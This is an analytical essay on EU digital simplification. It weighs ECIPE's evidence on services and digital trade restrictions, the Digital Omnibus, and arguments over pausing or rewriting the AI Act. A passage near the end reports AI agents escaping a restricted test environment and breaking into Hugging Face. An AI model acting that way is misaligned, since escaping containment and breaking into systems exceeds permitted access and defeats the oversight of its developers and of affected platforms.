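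A second model in the annex gives stronger results. It combines the STRI with each sector's purchases of digital services as a share of its output. A one-standard-deviation rise in this combined measure goes with 22.6% less value added and 16.9% lower labour productivity, both highly significant. But one standard deviation is a very large change, at least 0.016 judging by the published coefficients. In French chemicals, where digital inputs equalled 2% of output in 2018, the STRI would have to rise by at least 0.8 on its scale of 0 to 1 for a change that large.

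The results also change a good deal when the authors examine one technology at a time. In the first model, none of the six technologies has a significant interaction with the STRI for value added, and five of the six estimates are positive, the opposite of the headline result. In the second, the effect on value added becomes positive and significant when electronic invoicing replaces the TRI. Some instability is expected because these tests use fewer observations, but the results still make the 1.3% figure look fragile.

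Missing data may be part of the problem. Only 2014 and 2015 have figures for all six technologies, and 2020 has figures only for cloud computing. Guinea and colleagues warn that such changes would make comparisons over time invalid, so they publish average TRI scores for the whole period. But the regression must use yearly scores, because its controls would cancel out an index that never changed. The controls for each sector and year correct some of the resulting distortion, but probably not all of it.

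The authors describe their estimates as "robust correlations rather than causal relationships". For example, a fast-growing sector may buy more software because it is growing, and a government may protect a sector because it is weak.

### Which rules the evidence concerns

Even if the association is causal, it mostly concerns rules that the EU's digital simplification would not change. The STRI records many national restrictions, such as who may practise law or own a transport company. The OECD's main version measures the rules for suppliers from outside the European Economic Area, while a separate index, with much lower scores, covers trade within it. The 1.3% calculation implies an average STRI of about 0.19, which suggests that Guinea and colleagues used the main version. If so, their result provides little evidence about barriers between member states, which are central to their argument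 about the single market.

The Digital Omnibus, by contrast, amends EU data laws. These include the Data Act, the Data Governance Act, the Open Data Directive and the rules on the free flow of non-personal data, according to *Digital Omnibus package*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Merging or repealing these four laws, all of which ECIPE's economists counted, would reduce the number of pages but would not help a Greek engineer who wants to work in Austria.

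ECIPE nevertheless presented the second brief as a "wake-up call" for the officials preparing the omnibus. The brief concludes, more cautiously, that removing digital barriers alone would have only limited impact while broader restrictions on services remain.

The lack of a significant result for the DSTRI doesn't prove that EU digital laws are harmless. The data end in 2021, before the DMA, the DSA or the AI Act applied, and the authors say the OECD's indices capture such laws poorly.

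In *After the DMA, the DSA and the New AI regulation*, ECIPE's Erixon, Guinea and colleagues (2022) had already asked which countries would bear the costs of these three laws. They divided 18 member states into three groups: five small northern economies such as Sweden and Ireland, seven in central and eastern Europe, and six on the continent, including Germany and France. They compared the groups' data, skills and research, their specialisations, how much they trade and how many new firms they create. They expected the groups that depend more on a technology to lose more from restrictions on it.

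By this method the northern countries are the most exposed to rules on cloud computing, data and AI, and in most respects to rules on online platforms. Sweden's digital services firms, for example, spend 3.6% of their value added on research, while Germany's spend 1.2%. The continental group is the most exposed to rules on robotics. Erixon and colleagues also expected small firms to suffer more than large ones, because they buy in digital services that large firms can build for themselves. The DMA binds only the largest platforms, so it would hurt small firms indirectly, through more expensive or less useful services.

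These rankings are informed predictions from descriptive data, and they don't measure what the laws cost. They also assume that the laws will act mainly as restrictions, though the authors think there are good reasons to expect some of the benefits the Commission predicts, such as more competition and greater trust in AI. Their criticism of the Commission is more convincing. The Commission's assessment of the DSA predicted a gain of 0.3–0.4% of GDP and counted the direct cost of compliance, but no indirect costs.

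According to a footnote, companies with an interest in digital regulation fund ECIPE's work in this field. They include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which are all now subject to the DMA, and European companies such as Ericsson, SAP and Siemens.

### Too little simplification or too much?

ECIPE's economists have been unimpressed by the omnibus bills so far. In spring 2025 Erixon wrote that the first one "won't move the needle much" on regulatory costs, let alone on economic activity. The Commission's own figures support him. The €37.5 billion a year it hopes to save companies is about 0.2% of the EU's GDP, while European productivity is roughly a fifth below America's. Lighter paperwork might also encourage some investment, but only a large increase would make a visible difference.

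Erixon wants much larger reforms to capital, energy and technology markets. He also wants a deeper single market in services, which he says would mean removing both EU and national rules. This recommendation fits the regression results better than the digital omnibus does, because his colleagues found an effect only for restrictions on services.

In September 2025, Dugo called the results of simplification "modest" but welcomed the planned "28th regime", a single set of EU rules that innovative firms could use to expand across borders instead of dealing with 27 national systems. How much it helps will depend on its scope. A common company form makes it easier to set up and raise money in another country, but it doesn't open professions that require a national licence. Dugo also feared that planned laws on digital networks, quantum technology and advanced materials could bring "a new wave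 of regulation".

Guinea and colleagues were more hopeful about the digital omnibus, which they thought could become one of the EU's most significant efforts in recent years if it succeeded. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 alongside the separate bill on the AI Act. Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on the AI bill in early May 2026 but were still negotiating changes to the data laws in mid-June, according to Renaissance Numérique (2026), a French think tank.

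Many other think tanks share ECIPE's view that EU law is too complicated. CEPS (2026), a large Brussels institute, says no one disputes that regulatory burdens put companies in the EU at a competitive disadvantage. In *EU simplification will fail without better governance*, also written for CEPS, Arnal (2025) describes a growing view that EU rules are poorly designed and hard to implement. The think tanks disagree about how the Commission is simplifying the rules and what is lost in the process.

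Under its own "better regulation" system, the Commission is supposed to gather evidence and assess impacts before it changes the law. Bruegel counts the current simplification drive as a significant exception, and finds no evidence that burden-reduction programmes have had the desired effects. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation, thinks that several omnibus proposals rest on scant evidence and that some could raise costs by adding red tape. It credits the Commission, however, with consulting more actively on which laws to simplify.

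The Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin considers the savings estimates for the digital package simplistic and one-sided. It also warns that looser rules could entrench foreign technology companies in markets they already dominate. Guinea and colleagues at ECIPE, by contrast, want to keep Europe open to American suppliers because European firms need their technology to compete. Someone who accepts this view will worry more about how quickly firms adopt that technology than about who gains from looser data rules.

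Others object to the loss of protection itself. An essay in Social Europe argues that the omnibuses rewrite EU laws "always in a pro-business direction", and cites the weakening of large companies' duty to check their suppliers. CEPS (2025) proposes a middle course. Each change would come with a statement that it doesn't make the EU's legal goals harder to reach, any delay would have a fixed end date, and companies would report their data once, to a single collection point. These objections are compatible with Erixon's complaint, because a bill can remove a protection people valued and still be too small to affect growth.

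ECIPE and the critics of the omnibuses also make a similar complaint about the Commission's assessments. In 2022 Erixon and colleagues objected that the Commission counted only the direct costs of new digital laws. The Jacques Delors Centre now objects that it counts mainly the savings from loosening them. Guinea and du Roy want the EU to give some of the assessment work to a body outside the Commission, modelled on Australia's Productivity Commission or the US Congressional Budget Office. Bruegel suggests a dedicated commissioner for better regulation, and a pause in new legislation at the beginning and end of each Commission's term.

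## The AI Act: pause it, cancel it or rewrite it

ECIPE's director, Erixon, wanted the EU to go beyond delaying the AI Act and replace it with a law that would encourage investment in AI and experiments with it. In spring 2025 he wrote that the Act had not taken effect yet, and that making sure it never did was "perhaps the single most consequential action" open to the EU. In fact its bans on practices such as social scoring had applied since February 2025, though its heaviest duties were still to come.

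Dozens of European start-ups and investors signed an open letter in June 2025 asking the EU to "stop the clock" by postponing the dates on which parts of the Act would apply, according to Sifted's *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*. Several governments, including Denmark's, also wanted a delay. That autumn Erixon, in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, called these proposals "awkward", because a delay doesn't improve a law. He proposed cancelling the Act and writing a better one.

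His objection doesn't apply to everyone who wanted more time. Kroet's *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* quotes businesses that asked for a "two-year clock-stop" partly so that the EU could simplify the rules further.

### Mazzini's criticism of the rules for general-purpose models

Erixon begins with an interview that Gabriele Mazzini gave to the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in September 2025. Mazzini was the lead author of the Commission's original proposal and has since left for MIT. He objects mainly to the chapter on general-purpose models.

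Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes the interview at length. When ChatGPT appeared, the Council was a week away from settling its position on the Act. Politicians came under "enormous time pressure". Warnings of disaster made this worse, as did an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The politicians' terms were ending in spring 2024, so they wanted a law quickly. They added rules for models to a nearly finished text, but did not adapt the risk tiers, which the Commission had designed before generative AI became popular. Mazzini now wants the EU to stop the Act and undo what already applies, or change it substantially.

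Erixon says that the ChatGPT model behind this alarm came out in early 2024, but negotiators had already agreed on the Act in December 2023, so that model could not have caused the new chapter. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, which gave lawmakers about a year to work on the chapter. That is quick for such a complicated subject, but not quite the panic that Erixon describes.

Mazzini criticises more than the model rules, though Erixon takes him to imply that they are the whole problem, and rejects that view. In *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, Spence reports that Mazzini objects to the ban on systems that infer race from biometric data, because a developer may need to do this to test a system for racial bias. Mazzini also regrets that small companies get no exemption based on turnover. He would have started sector by sector, with a few clearly defined high-risk uses. He told Spence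 that he still believed in regulating AI, but in the newspaper interview he doubted whether AI should have its own law.

### Rights and technology

More broadly, Erixon objects to protecting rights through a law about one technology. AI develops quickly and takes many forms, so he doubts that lawmakers can turn general rights into workable duties for it. He gives no example, but hiring illustrates the difficulty. If an employer unfairly rejects women, the harm is the same whether a manager or a neural network chose the candidates. Discrimination law covers both cases, but the AI Act adds duties only for the neural network, so it needs a definition of AI that will still make sense in ten years.

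In The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, the law professor Thibault Schrepel shares this worry and warns that a definition that looks broad in 2025 may be irrelevant by 2027. He proposes a more specific remedy than Erixon does. The EU would collect data on the Act's effects and revise the law if they exceeded set thresholds, such as a number of reported incidents or a level of compliance costs for small companies.

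However, general laws are hard to enforce when nobody can tell how a program reached its decision. A rejected applicant may suspect discrimination but have no way to prove it. The Act's duties to keep logs, document the system and check its training data could supply the evidence. Erixon doesn't discuss this advantage of rules written for AI.

### Two reasons for a pause

Erixon accepts that some arguments for a pause are reasonable. Many companies don't know what the Act requires of them, and may not invest until they do. An American entrepreneur told the blog Silicon Continent that he would stay out of Europe because his tutoring software, which adapts lessons to each pupil, would soon be illegal there. According to the blog, the Act would classify the software as high-risk and ban only a feature that inferred pupils' emotions. His mistake supports Erixon's point about uncertainty, though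 clearer guidance might have helped him as much as a delay.

The lack of technical standards supports it too. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

The other argument is that European companies have been slow to adopt AI. Erixon thinks that countries rarely catch up economically under muddled, restrictive rules, and that a pause might help persuade investors that Europe welcomes AI.

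Earlier in 2025, his colleague Guinea and others had written that 13.5% of EU companies had adopted AI by the end of 2024, compared with 50% in China, 59% in India and 40% worldwide. These figures come from different surveys. The European one is from a Eurostat survey of firms with ten or more employees. ECIPE took the others from a statement by business groups in the G7 countries, and the Chinese and Indian figures match those in a 2023 IBM survey of IT staff at companies with more than 1,000 employees. In Eurostat's 2024 survey, 41% of EU companies with at least 250 employees used AI, so comparing only large firms would remove most of the gap with China.

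Eurostat's 2025 survey found that 20% of all EU firms used AI. That share had risen by almost half in the year when the Act's first two stages began to apply. Adoption might have risen faster without the prospect of heavier duties, but these figures don't suggest that the Act halted it. Guinea and colleagues also give the EU's target as 75% of companies by 2040, but the target is for 2030, and firms that use cloud computing or big data also count towards it.

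### Why Erixon thinks one or two years would be too short

Erixon doubts that a pause of one or two years could achieve either aim, because Europe is too far behind in AI investment and development. He mentions estimates of how far behind it is but doesn't give any. A simpler reason to think he is right about investment is that a company that starts developing a medical device today expects to sell it for many years, so it must plan for duties that begin in 2028 almost as carefully as for those that begin in 2026.

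Erixon also thinks changing the AI Act alone would not be enough. The GDPR restricts the data developers can use, and companies have cited the Data Act and the DMA as reasons for keeping new AI services out of Europe. Consumer and product safety laws already cover much of what AI systems produce. He wants the EU to review all these laws together, because their effects build on one another, and complains that the analysis behind the Commission's AI Act proposal barely covered this.

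The tutoring software would work better the more it recorded about each pupil, but the GDPR bars companies from collecting more personal data than they need. The GDPR also limits important decisions made without human involvement, especially about children. The entrepreneur would still face both restrictions if the EU repealed the AI Act.

Erixon's "hunch" is that delaying or changing the AI Act alone would have little effect on technology or the economy. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in the spring that stopping the Act might be the most consequential thing the EU could do. Both claims could be true if every other single measure would achieve even less, but his spring post also listed reforms to capital and energy markets.

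The later view is more plausible. The EU AI Act Newsletter summarises a transatlantic study that found obstacles across the whole AI industry, including energy costs, scarce computing power and divided capital markets. The study concluded that the Act was unlikely to explain much of Europe's lag, since many of its provisions had not yet taken effect. A law can deter companies before it applies, as the entrepreneur's case suggests, but the Act can't have started Europe's lag, which began before the law was proposed.

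Guinea and colleagues were more selective. They suggested that the EU could pause the parts of its digital agenda that do the most economic harm. Their example was the DMA, which they say could cost over €1,100 per worker, citing a 2025 study by Cennamo and colleagues. They don't explain which workers or what period this covers. If it applied to all of the EU's roughly 200 million workers, the loss would be more than €220 billion, over twice what ECIPE's own 2020 study predicted for the planned platform rules. Pausing the DMA would differ from delaying the AI Act's later stages, because the largest platforms have had to obey the DMA since March 2024.

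### Draghi's speech and the Commission's reply

Erixon counted Draghi among the supporters of a pause, but Draghi's proposal was fairly narrow. Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, called the Act a source of uncertainty and asked the EU to pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks". He said the first rules to take effect had "landed without major complications" and the codes of practice for model developers had clarified who was responsible for what. Mazzini and Erixon had singled out this part of the Act as especially problematic.

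In the same speech, Draghi called for a radical simplification of the GDPR, which he said had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU firms relative to American ones. He and Erixon therefore agreed that other laws besides the AI Act needed attention, but disagreed about whether the Act was worth keeping.

The following week Yvo Volman, the Commission's director for data, told the European Parliament that there would be no "overall moratorium" on the Act. Kroet reports that he also ruled out a complete overhaul. The digital rights network EDRi, the consumer organisation BEUC and over 40 other associations urged the Commission not to make even limited changes. They said in their letter, quoted in Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*, that there was no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary.

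### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Two months later the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties after all. The rest of the Act would continue, which was consistent with Volman's statement, but the delay gave Draghi most of what he had asked for. Lawmakers separated the AI bill from the amendments to the data laws to pass it before the original deadline of 2 August 2026. Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July.

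The dates in the table come from the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems on the Act's list of uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
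| National "sandboxes", where firms test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI-generated child abuse images and non-consensual sexual images | none | 2 December 2026 |

The omnibus also changed the substance of the Act. An AI feature that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger nobody. Companies must help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough. Some relief for small firms, such as simpler documentation and lower penalties, now extends to slightly larger ones.

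Machinery is no longer directly subject to the Act's high-risk rules, and the Commission will write equivalent requirements under the separate machinery law. Developers may also use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in more kinds of system, subject to safeguards. This partly addresses Mazzini's worry about testing for racial bias, but the ban he criticised remains.

### How far the omnibus meets Erixon's demands

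Erixon got a delay of 12 to 16 months, which is within the range he had called too short. The Act keeps its risk tiers and most of its duties. The law firm White & Case advises businesses in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the extra time does not materially reduce the work they have to do.

Other critics of the Act were also disappointed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels has only gained time. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE had expected this. In February, its *AI omnibus* (2026) supported a delay because the standards were not ready, but called the other amendments modest.

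On general-purpose models, the EU moved away from what Mazzini and Erixon wanted. The omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office more power, including the right to inspect companies in person when it supervises AI systems built on these models. The rules for the models themselves became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

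The joint review that Erixon considers most important may still happen. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* describes the Commission's plan to adopt, in early 2027, a "digital fitness check" of the combined effect of EU digital rules. But a review may not lead to new legislation, and the EU has found the other half of its digital package harder to pass.

That half would amend the GDPR and the Data Act, but not the DMA. According to Rudl's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), EU governments agreed their position only in October 2026 and want to make it easier to train AI on personal data. Negotiations in Parliament stopped for a time because the largest political group, the centre-right EPP, was divided, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish employers' body Svenskt Näringsliv.

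### The case against delay

Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found that industry thought simplification was too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* argues that the EU is weakening safeguards before they have had a chance to work, and that it should have spent the time on guidance and enforcement. ECNL, a civil society law group, is slightly more positive in *AI Omnibus* (2026), because lawmakers rejected some of the most dangerous changes.

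Delay means less protection for the people these systems assess. If a hiring program rejects someone in early 2027, discrimination and data protection law will still apply, but the developer will not yet have to meet the Act's requirements on training data or record-keeping. Delay is also unfair to companies that prepared for August 2026, because they paid for compliance early while their competitors waited. If most of the standards are still missing in late 2027, companies may expect another postponement and put off the work again.

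Trade unions are most concerned about machinery. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives the example of a forklift truck whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. The Commission has until August 2028 to write the new requirements for such systems. Until then manufacturers can follow standards developed for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard can't create a protection the law doesn't contain. Their worry is partly about the final wording, since the Act's requirements would not have applied to high-risk systems in machinery until August 2027 anyway.

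Events in 2026 also strengthened the case for rules on the most powerful models. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, summarises the European reaction. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, praised the Act as a strong basis for dealing with such agents. Axel Voss, a German MEP from the EPP, said its enforcement was not good enough.

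The break-in is a problem for Mazzini's account, because the chapter he attributes to alarm is the one that requires developers to reduce the risk of losing control of their models. It is a weaker argument against the omnibus, which delayed the high-risk rules but left the model rules on schedule. It also does not prove that the chapter works. The incident happened a few weeks before the Commission could fine model developers, and it was unclear whether the rules covered it, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Uuk also cites a *New York Times* report that the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people.

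ECIPE does not appear to have published a response to the final omnibus or to these incidents. The better law Erixon wants would now have to deal with them. A rewritten Act could drop many of the duties he dislikes, but it would need to specify what developers must do while still testing a model.
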